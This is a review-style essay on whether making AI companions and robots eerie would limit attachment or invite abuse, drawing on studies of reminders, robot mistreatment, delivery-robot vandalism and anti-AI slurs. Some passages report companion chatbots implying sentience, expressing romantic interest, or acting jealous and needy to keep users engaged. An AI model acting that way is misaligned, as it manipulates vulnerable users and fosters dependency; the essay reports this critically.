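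A larger study of an artificial figure found no sign that eeriness mattered. Lee, Chang and Chan-Olmsted (2025), in *Will you accept a virtual human as a friend?*, surveyed 743 South Korean Instagram users in February 2023. The participants spent one minute looking through the posts of Rozy, a computer-generated fashion influencer. They then said how useful she would be to chat with when they felt low, how easy this would be, how eerie she was, and whether they intended to accept such a figure as a friend. To find out whether eeriness put off people who otherwise saw the point of her, the researchers tested for an interaction, which in simplified form is:

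intention = a + b × usefulness + c × eeriness + d × (usefulness × eeriness)

If Rozy's eeriness weakened the effect of usefulness on intention, d would be negative. The interaction with eeriness was not significant for usefulness (p = .091) or ease of use (p = .376). Eeriness and intention were almost uncorrelated (r = −.04), while usefulness and intention were strongly correlated (r = .79).

Lee and colleagues suggest that technology may have moved virtual humans past the uncanny valley. The result could also come from how they measured eeriness. Their scale used three word pairs from Ho and MacDorman's index, such as "uninspiring" to "spine-tingling", and some participants who rated Rozy as spine-tingling may have meant it as praise.

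Results for other virtual figures are mixed. Alipour and colleagues describe an experiment in which 362 people saw Instagram posts by another virtual influencer, Miquela, in various moods. Eeriness did alter the link between people's feelings about her and what they intended to do, such as follow her. In *Human-like, Animal-like, or Object-like?* (2026), which tested virtual doctors, people who found the humanlike doctor eerier reported slightly less emotional resonance with it, but the correlation was not statistically significant (−.19, p = .234). That p-value implies about 40 participants, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −.47 to +.13, a range too wide to distinguish a useful effect from none.

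None of these experiments involved people who were already attached to the figure they rated. Over six months, for *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 American adults who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, and eight of them kept a diary for four weeks. Many participants recognized the risk of dependency, but this rarely led anyone to stop. The results suggest that an attached user can have misgivings for months without leaving. The study did not examine eeriness, though, and the finding may not apply to it, because a worry about dependency is a considered judgement and eeriness is a feeling.

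### Milder ways to limit attachment

#### Reminders

Lawmakers have chosen reminders, a gentler method than eeriness. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires companies to remind users at least once every three hours that the companion is not a person. According to *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), the reminder must also say that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion". California passed a similar law in October 2025, with rules that focus more narrowly on minors.

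A reminder that a chatbot is an AI can't do much by informing users, because almost all of them already know. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which only some participants saw a label saying that they were talking to an AI. Of those who saw no label, 98% still knew that they had talked to a chatbot, and nearly a third thought they had seen a label. Participants were less persuaded when told that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. A notice may therefore work better when it tells users something they don't know, such as that the company earns more when they stay longer. But the experiment measured persuasion, and attachment may not respond in the same way.

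Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and media, argue that reminders could make matters worse. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* (2026) summarizes their opinion paper, which makes three points:

- People in relationships with chatbots know that their companions aren't human, and become attached anyway.
- Many confide in a chatbot precisely because it is not human and so won't judge them or gossip. Confiding deepens attachment, so a reminder could encourage the closeness it is meant to prevent.
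- An isolated person who hears that their one source of support isn't human may feel more alone. In the worst case, they may think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot, a wish that appeared in the last message of one young person who died.

Interviews with users support the first point well. The other two are predictions based on research on self-disclosure and loneliness and on a few tragic cases. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo call for studies to test them.

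Researchers disagree most sharply about when reminders should appear. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a 2026 review, agrees that a single notice may not prevent attachment and recommends continual reminders, for example during emotionally charged exchanges. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry most about reminders at those moments and think they would do less harm in calmer conversations. A trial could test this by varying when the same reminder appears.

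If they are right, unsettling design is a worse choice than a written notice. An eerie voice reminds the user with every sentence that something is off. A company can withhold a notice while a user is in distress, but to remove the eeriness it would have to change the companion's voice during the crisis.

#### Less warmth

Designers could also make a companion less affectionate from the start, but the evidence that this would weaken attachment is indirect. Participants in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues agreed more with a warmer chatbot's wrong answers, but they only answered quiz questions and had no time to grow fond of it.

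*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a three-week trial that assigned 183 people to chat with Replika every day or to play word games. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. Within the chatbot group, people who longed more for connection saw Replika as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported a greater effect on their dealings with other people.

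A plainer, cooler companion might reduce those effects. But the researchers controlled who used Replika, not how human each person found it, so a personal trait such as a vivid imagination could explain both that perception and the effects. They also measured effects on social life, and someone can be deeply attached to a companion without their friendships changing.

Lowering the warmth of a companion that people already love can upset them, as the protests over GPT-4o showed. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi would keep the warmth but remove the pressure to stay. They want companions that never act jealous, needy or hurt when a user leaves, and that let users delete memories, pause or end the relationship. They also propose comparing a companion that pressures people to stay with one that lets them leave.

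#### Fewer claims of feeling

Moore and colleagues recommend that general-purpose chatbots stop implying that they are sentient and stop expressing romantic or platonic interest in users. Suleyman wants much the same. These changes would directly weaken the impression that somebody is there and make reminders more credible. In the 19 chat logs, about 21% of the chatbot's messages suggested that it could feel, so one notice denying it would have had little effect.

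Restricting what chatbots say about feelings would make them less useful for fiction, since characters in a story need feelings. Moore and colleagues reply that one of their users began by writing fiction with a chatbot and ended up believing that it was a sentient version of a character. A bigger concern is that the restriction may not be enough, because a chatbot that never mentions feelings still responds immediately and remembers. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* describes a romance that began after a companion thanked its "human partner" at the end of an essay, even though the phrase acknowledged the difference between them.

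### Unease at first contact

The best argument for unsettling design is that it could prevent attachments, even if it can't undo them. The Replika trial's researchers cite evidence that people need about a week of regular use to form a bond, and unease might last that long. In the experiment by Złotowski and colleagues, a robot's eeriness fell only slightly over three conversations, though all three took place within about an hour. Shin, Song and Chock's participants turned away eerie strangers before a bond had formed. If unease led a new user to keep her troubles to herself, the companion would learn less about her, and the shared history that deepens a bond would build more slowly.

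Whether eeriness weakens attachment depends on whether people first use the chatbot as a companion. Most of the adults whom Vecchione and colleagues followed had first used theirs for work, schoolwork or planning, and drifted into personal subjects so gradually that many didn't notice. One, who noticed only after an upsetting conversation, said, "I don't think I actually realized it was happening". By then they would have known the chatbot's voice for months, and any early unease would have arisen while they were using it for emails and schedules. People are more likely to still be wary when they start talking to a companion app about personal subjects, so an eerie design would have a better chance of weakening attachment there than in an ordinary assistant.

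To weaken attachment, unease would also have to deter the people most at risk. The Replika trial suggests that people who long for connection are the quickest to see a chatbot as human, and they have the most reason to put up with a strange voice. A plainly artificial companion might even suit them, if Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right that people confide in machines because machines don't judge. But people may not confide as much in an eerie machine, since they may feel judged by something that unsettles them.

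Some of the people deterred by unease would lose real help. Teenagers on Reddit wrote that companions had helped them through hard moments, and when a company restricted minors, one lost an app that had supported their mental health. Several of Vecchione and colleagues' participants could not afford therapy. One wanted someone to talk things through with but had nobody. If a chatbot were creepy enough to keep that person from growing attached, they probably wouldn't confide in it either.

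## Does eeriness provoke contempt and abuse?

Someone who dislikes an eerie companion can close the app, and then she loses its help and harms nobody else. But Foley's critics expect people to despise a creepy machine, insult or attack it, and perhaps start treating other people the same way.

### Avoiding, despising and attacking

These reactions can occur separately. Suppose the woman with high blood pressure dislikes the odd voice. She may hang up and never call again, which is avoidance. She may think it's a stupid machine but take its advice anyway, which is contempt. Or she may swear at it, which is abuse whether or not she despises it.

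Avoidance is the best-supported reaction to eeriness. Players in an investment game entrusted less money to robots with eerie faces, and people tended to turn down friend requests from strangers with eerie avatars. Both experiments recorded one-off choices, though, and neither gave participants a chance to be cruel.

People who avoid an agent have fewer chances to abuse it, so a design could make conversations nastier and still reduce the total amount of abuse:

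total abuse = users × conversations per user × share of conversations that include abuse

Suppose 1,000 people each talk to a chatbot 20 times a month, and 10% of the conversations include abuse, for a total of 2,000 abusive conversations. If an eerie voice drives away half the users and raises the share of abusive conversations to 15%, the total falls to 1,500. But the remaining users now average three abusive conversations a month instead of two, so critics who worry about cruelty becoming a habit would still have reason for concern.

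To show that eeriness provokes abuse, researchers would have to vary how eerie an agent is, check that people feel the difference, and then let them choose whether to mistreat it. The last step is hard. Bartneck and Keijsers (2020) point out in *The morality of abusing a robot* that attacks can destroy expensive robots, that ethics boards may object, and that people tend to behave well when researchers are watching. Telling people to smash a cheap robot avoids some of these problems but may measure obedience. The early experiments in *Exploring the abuse of robots* (Bartneck and Hu, 2008) suggested that people's destructiveness depended partly on how intelligent the robot seemed. The later experiments on abuse have each left out at least one of the three steps, so any evidence that eeriness provokes abuse is indirect.

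### Insults and sexual comments

People abused chatbots long before the present generation of AI. *ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021) collected messages that people had sent to three systems: ELIZA, a rule-based imitation psychotherapist; Alana, a chatbot for Amazon's Alexa; and CarbonBot, a Facebook Messenger bot that promoted carbon offsets for flights. Eight gender studies students labelled 6,837 of the messages, with at least three judging each one.

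Abuse made up 27.2% of the students' labels for Alana, 21.2% for ELIZA and 6.7% for CarbonBot. The first two figures overstate how common abuse was, because the researchers oversampled conversations containing offensive keywords. The students labelled every message to CarbonBot, so only its figure estimates an ordinary rate of abuse.

In Cercas Curry and colleagues' study of three chatbots, about 92% of the abuse targeted the chatbot itself. Sexual harassment made up about 40% of the abuse, sexism 19% and attacks on the system's intelligence 12%. Alana, which had a female name and voice, received more sexual harassment and sexist abuse than the other two. People rarely proposition something that repels them, so most of this abuse doesn't look like a reaction to eeriness, although harassment can express contempt. Cercas Curry and colleagues point to the chatbots' personas, the intimacy of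 a private conversation, and the gap between the systems' apparent and actual abilities as possible explanations. Frustration with that gap would explain the insults to the chatbots' intelligence, even if users felt no unease.

Human likeness may also invite abuse. In 283 conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot that people mostly use for amusement, users made more insulting and sexual comments when it behaved more like a person. Some people may enjoy insulting only something that seems able to take offence. But nobody varied Cleverbot's behaviour, so the conversations can't show that its human likeness caused the abuse. The abuse could instead have made Cleverbot seem more human, because it draws its replies from things that earlier users typed, and a user who swears at it may get a livelier answer.

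If human likeness attracts abuse, a plainly artificial chatbot should receive less of it. The amount of abuse Foley's slightly odd chatbot would receive is harder to predict, because a voice with misplaced pauses can still sound mostly human. Users who tease or harass a humanlike chatbot might also mock its oddity.

### Machines that seem mindless

People treat machines with less consideration than they treat people, even when nobody has tried to make the machines eerie. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined 146 studies comparing how people responded to artificial agents and to humans who performed equally well. People were less generous and cooperative towards the agents, a medium-to-large difference. They also showed less moral concern, such as feeling less guilt, a small-to-medium difference.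 They trusted agents and humans about equally.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that people value agents for their usefulness but not for their own sake. This is a mild form of contempt, and it doesn't prevent reliance, because a user can think a chatbot unworthy of courtesy and still believe what it tells her. But giving a robot less money in a game is much less hostile than kicking it, and the meta-analysis did not test whether people treated eerier agents worse.

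Keijsers and Bartneck (2018), in *Mindless Robots get Bullied*, came closer to measuring abuse. They recorded how aggressively people spoke to virtual robots that looked more or less human. They first primed some participants to feel powerful, because research on people suggests that power makes others seem less than fully human. The less mind participants attributed to the robot, the more aggressively they spoke to it. Humanlike appearance alone did not predict aggression. Unexpectedly, participants primed to feel powerful abused the less humanlike robot significantly less.

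The link with mind attribution was only a correlation, and it may partly reflect participants excusing their own behavior. People who hurt someone often play down the victim's ability to think and feel, which lets them keep seeing themselves as decent. Participants who had just insulted a robot had a similar reason to decide that it had no mind.

The effects of eeriness depend on its cause. If a chatbot unnerves people because it seems able to feel, as Gray and Wegner's supercomputer did, that impression should make them less likely to insult it. But an avatar with lifeless eyes might be eerie because it seems to have no mind, which could make abuse easier.

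#### What people condemn and what they do

Telling people that a robot has a mind seems to change how they judge abuse of it but not how they treat it. In an online study by Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel (2021), *Pay Them No Mind*, 193 people read about someone mistreating a robot. In one story, the robot asked to stay in sleep mode because it would lose awareness if switched off, and the person switched it off anyway. Some participants first read that the robot could think and feel, and others that it only appeared to. Those told it could think and feel condemned the mistreatment slightly more (3.27 against 2.96 on a seven-point scale).

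In a second experiment, 67 people met Vector, a small robot with animated eyes. They practised commands and gestures that included stroking it, calling it a bad robot and shaking it upside down. Afterwards they chose one of four reviews to appear beside Vector on the laboratory's open day. Two were condescending, and one called Vector "just a silly little robot". People who had read that Vector could think and feel were not significantly less likely to choose a condescending review.

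The experiment could have missed a real effect. With about 33 people in each group, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a drop in condescending choices from 50% to about 18%, but a much lower chance of detecting a drop to 35%. An unkind review is also a mild form of abuse, and people might hesitate to shout at a robot that they were happy to patronize.

Keijsers and colleagues also suggest that having a mind can make a robot more attractive to bullies, since humiliation only makes sense if the victim can feel it. They cite interviews with children who had hit and insulted a robot called Robovie in a Japanese shopping mall. Most of the children thought the robot was more like a human than a machine, and about half thought it could perceive its surroundings.

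Signs of distress may still affect people who don't set out to abuse a robot. According to Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy*, people in one set of experiments felt guiltier about shaking a robot when it cried. A crying robot could easily be eerie too, in which case a company that saw less abuse could not tell whether guilt or eeriness had caused it.

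### Watching a robot being hurt

*Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the experiment most relevant to this question, measured how bystanders reacted to robot abuse. Its 201 participants each watched one of three videos, all about 35 seconds long. In the first, a person broke the legs of a spider-like robot one by one. In the second, people kicked and pushed a two-legged robot so that it kept falling over. In the third, people hit, shoved and taunted a humanoid robot. Software tracked the viewers' faces through their webcams, and the viewers then rated the robot and their own feelings.

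| Robot | Humanness rating | Eeriness compared with the two-legged robot | Anger people reported | Guilt people reported | Brief angry expressions per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 2.01 | −0.69 | 3.04 | 2.70 | 0.01 |
| Two-legged | 2.52 | 0 | 4.19 | 3.46 | 0.42 |
| Humanoid | 2.76 | −0.39 | 4.12 | 3.15 | 0.06 |

People rated the two-legged robot the eeriest, and their faces showed the most anger when they watched people abuse it. Yang and colleagues conclude that an uncanny robot makes people feel more protective. If that held generally, it would count against the critics' fear that disgust makes cruelty seem acceptable.

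Several details weaken the conclusion. The difference in eeriness between the two-legged robot and the humanoid was not statistically significant, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.85, although their "spine-tingling" ratings did differ, by 0.67 points. The two robots' humanness ratings didn't differ significantly either, so the experiment can't show that eeriness rose and then fell as the robots became more human. The two-legged robot was also rated only 2.52 for humanness, far from the almost human figure Mori described.

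Each robot appeared in a single video, and the videos showed different kinds of violence. Watching a robot fall repeatedly may be more upsetting than watching someone snap plastic legs. Viewers rated eeriness after watching, so the violence, or the stumbling it caused, could have made the robot look eerie, rather than the eeriness making the violence look worse.

The measure of anger is also fragile. It counted angry expressions that lasted less than a second, so an average of 0.42 means that more than half of the people who watched the two-legged robot showed none. The software could not distinguish anger at the attackers from anger at the robot or the survey. Self-reported anger was almost the same for the two-legged robot and the humanoid. Yang and colleagues describe guilt as significantly higher for the humanoid than for the spider, but their comparison shows only a marginal difference.

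Most importantly, the participants only watched abuse. Someone who is angry to see a stranger kick a robot might still swear at a chatbot in private. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that eeriness removes all moral concern, but little reason to think it increases concern.

In written comments, one viewer of the spider video reasoned that it "can't feel any pain, so it's no big deal", while others felt sorry for it but thought their pity irrational. As the robots became more humanlike, more viewers condemned the attackers' character, and some wanted robots to have protections like those for animals. Since this concern grew with human likeness, an eerie robot that looked nothing like a person or an animal might not have received it.

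Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, examine how people's moral values affect such reactions. They also report 201 participants and the same three kinds of robot, so the two papers probably share their data. If so, the second isn't an independent replication of the first.

#### Sympathy for machines with minds

Jan-Philipp Stein, who helped name the uncanny valley of mind, later tested whether sympathy could overcome it. In *Improving Evaluations of Advanced Robots by Depicting Them in Harmful Situations*, Grundke, Stein and Appel (2022) described the humanoid robot Atlas to 559 people as either a simple tool or a machine that could think and feel. Half then watched Atlas stacking boxes, while the other half watched a man use a hockey stick to push a box out of the robot's reach and then knock the robot to the ground.

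The attack raised empathy from 2.35 to 3.45 on a five-point scale, but liking only from 3.70 to 3.84. In a second experiment with 396 people, the attack raised empathy less, and liking fell from 3.56 to 3.42, though not significantly. In both experiments, people who felt more empathy liked the robot more, but with empathy held constant, the attack made people like it less. Grundke and colleagues suspect that a robot looks incompetent when a man can knock it over with a stick.

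Describing Atlas as having a mind didn't make people like it less in the first experiment, and in the second they liked it more (3.61 against 3.38), so there was no aversion for sympathy to overcome. Viewers may not have believed the description, because Atlas looks very mechanical and does nothing in the videos that suggests feeling. The researchers also measured liking rather than eeriness. Their results suggest that violence against a robot can make people feel sorry for it, but not that sympathy removes unease.

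People can disapprove of abuse without feeling any sympathy for the victim. Bartneck and Keijsers showed 127 people videos of the same acts against either a human or a robot. A video studio had filmed a man being bullied, then made a second version that replaced him with a computer-generated robot. Participants judged the acts about equally immoral. The experiment would probably have missed any difference smaller than medium-sized, but there was no sign that people think anything is permissible with a robot. When the victim fought back, though, participants judged the robot more harshly than the man.

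### Fear of being replaced

Hostility may come from a source other than eeriness. One theory predicts that people will resent capable machines for threatening their sense of being special, and experiments support part of that prediction. Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, showed people videos of robots presented as either able or unable to act autonomously, including by disregarding human commands. People who saw the autonomous robots considered them a greater threat to jobs, safety and resources, and to human identity. They also had more negative attitudes to robots and were more opposed to robotics research.

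In an earlier experiment by the same group (Yogeeswaran et al., 2016), participants saw either a very humanlike android or a plainer humanoid robot. When they learned that such robots could outperform people at various tasks, the android seemed more threatening than the humanoid. Without that information, the two seemed about equally threatening. A humanlike appearance alone was apparently not enough to make people feel threatened, but it made a robot that could outperform them harder to accept.

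Opposing research is not abuse, and neither experiment let people mistreat a robot. In another experiment, participants taught a robot and cut its energy supply after each wrong answer, and the researchers treated harsher cuts as aggression. Participants who saw more mind in the robot punished it less, unless they had first watched a video about the threat that robots might pose. Among those who had watched the video, seeing more mind in the robot was associated with harsher punishment.

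Given that reversal, a machine that seems to have feelings might arouse pity in people who think it harmless and anger in people who fear for their jobs. The researchers measured mind perception after the punishment, so they can't show which came first. But if the reversal is real, an unsettling feature such as an emotional voice could increase hostility among people who already feel threatened.

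### Attacks in public places

People do attack machines in the street, including some delivery robots with friendly faces. Uber Eats robots with animated eyes arrived in Philadelphia in 2026. Within three weeks, according to Billy Penn (2026), videos showed people sitting on them, covering them in graffiti and kicking one over. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philadelphians are messing with Uber Eats delivery robots* (2026) compares these attacks to one in 2015, when vandals in the city beheaded hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot.

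Mori's kind of eeriness is a poor explanation for the abuse of a box on wheels, which looks nothing like a person. Lindsay Ouellette, a psychologist at Temple University, tested other motives for her doctoral dissertation. She compared kicking a robot because it was malfunctioning with kicking it for $100. She expected people to be more willing to punish a faulty robot, but the money had a stronger effect. Humanlike features made no clear difference to people's willingness to harm the robot.

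How people describe robots seems to matter more than how companies design them, and companies have much less control over the descriptions. In a second experiment in *From Fiction to Friction*, Ouellette (2025) changed how the robots were presented and found more aggression towards those presented in dehumanizing terms. Billy Penn also reports that people who had kicked robots consistently talked about them in ways that made the harm seem normal.

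Donald Hantula, who supervised Ouellette's research, suspects that much of the damage is ordinary vandalism by people who would damage bus stops and street signs if there were no robots. Robots also attract people who want attention online. In 2025, a robotics company sued the livestreamer IShowSpeed for damaging its robot during a broadcast. Hantula advises designers to leave delivery robots as "rectangles on wheels", an unmistakably artificial design.

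Some people have concrete reasons for disliking delivery robots. The OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles* (2026) reports that a cyclist suffered a head injury and a broken collarbone, and that residents complained of blocked pavements. Robots in Chicago have crashed through the glass walls of bus stops. A more appealing face wouldn't do much to placate someone who had to push a wheelchair into the road to get past a robot.

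#### Driverless cars

Attacks on driverless cars are even clearer evidence against eeriness as an explanation for abuse, since these machines look like cars. Fortune (2025) reported that people vandalized Waymo's driverless taxis during protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids. After an attack in San Francisco, Gizmodo described residents' frustration over safety and the use of their streets.

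*Robot Vandalism* (2026) examines the burning of the Los Angeles taxis, the destruction of hitchBOT, and a 2017 attack on a Knightscope security robot in San Francisco. It argues that some attacks are political, because the machines represent a wider struggle over power and public space. The argument is an interpretation of three cases, so it can't show what every attacker felt. It fits the timing of the Los Angeles fires, which happened during a protest about something else.

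Ryan Calo, co-director of the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington, suggests another explanation in the lab's *Waymos' lack of humanity may help rationalize violence, Co-Director says* (2025). He thinks people may find Waymos easy to attack because the cars have no human characteristics, and he doubts they would do the same to something that seemed more like a person.

Evidence from robots gives little support to the idea that looking almost human protects against abuse. Ouellette found that humanlike features gave no protection, and Shiomi, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *RoboHara (Robot Harassment)*, report people harassing a very humanlike robot during a long experiment. Their observations show that looking almost human doesn't reliably prevent harassment, but not whether a plainer robot would have fared better or worse.

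Nobody in these reports asked attackers whether they found the machines eerie. A few may have felt uneasy about the vehicles' cameras, but that would be a worry about surveillance rather than eeriness.

#### Slurs

"Clanker", a term for robots in *Star Wars*, has become an insult for AI systems. To study whom such hostility targets, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities between November 2022 and June 2026. After removing deleted and very short posts, they used a language model to find posts rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion. They checked the model's labels against human ones.

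In four large communities about AI in general, 4.4% of posts were toxic, and 67.5% of those, or about 3% of all posts, attacked AI systems or companies. In 21 communities devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI, 30.0% of posts were toxic. These figures don't show how the wider public talks, since people who join a forum for arguing about AI tend to have strong feelings about it.

The researchers counted attacks on AI systems and on AI companies together, so their totals don't distinguish an insult to a chatbot's voice from an insult to its maker. The campaigns they describe concern AI-generated images, low-quality content and the collection of artists' work. A digital artist may hate an image generator because a company trained it on her drawings, even if she finds its pictures beautiful. An eerie design would not cause or resolve that grievance, though it might make the generator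 easier for angry people to mock.

### From machines to people

The most serious objection to an eerie design that invites abuse is Kate Darling's suggestion that callousness towards lifelike machines might spread to living things. Bartneck and Keijsers make a similar argument, but their experiment recorded only how people judged abuse, and judging an act to be wrong might even make people less likely to copy it.

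Finding out whether abusing chatbots makes people ruder to each other would require a randomized experiment. If a survey found that people who swear at chatbots also shout at waiters, the chatbots might have taught them to shout, or they might be rude to everyone. Researchers would have to randomly assign people to an agent that tolerated insults or one that ended the conversation when insulted, then observe how they treated a real person days or weeks later. They would also need a group who used no agent, in case ending the conversation made people angrier.

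For an eerie voice to harm people in this way, it would have to increase abuse of the agent, and that abuse would have to change how users treat others. The size of the harm is roughly:

effect on people = effect of eeriness on abuse × effect of abuse on treatment of people

Both effects could be real and their product could still be very small. If each had a modest standardized size of 0.2, the product would be 0.04. Researchers would need nearly 5,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that size. An experiment with a few hundred participants that found no spillover would therefore be weak evidence that spillover is absent in a chatbot with a hundred million users, where even a tiny effect could matter.

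Eeriness might also make people treat an agent worse without making them treat other people worse. People who kick a vending machine rarely kick shopkeepers, and users may see an eerie chatbot as more like the vending machine. If so, the lifelike chatbots that people abuse now would be a greater danger, because talking to them is closer practice for talking to people. A mechanical voice would make a chatbot seem less like a person without making anyone uneasy.

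People already attack each other directly over AI. Zhang and colleagues found that in communities that support AI, 67.2% of toxic posts attacked people who oppose it. Among opponents, "cogsucker" has become an insult for people attached to chatbots. Someone who loves an AI companion that others find creepy may face more of this contempt than someone who loves a charming one. If so, companies that make companions eerie to protect lonely users from attachment would also give other people another reason to mock those users.
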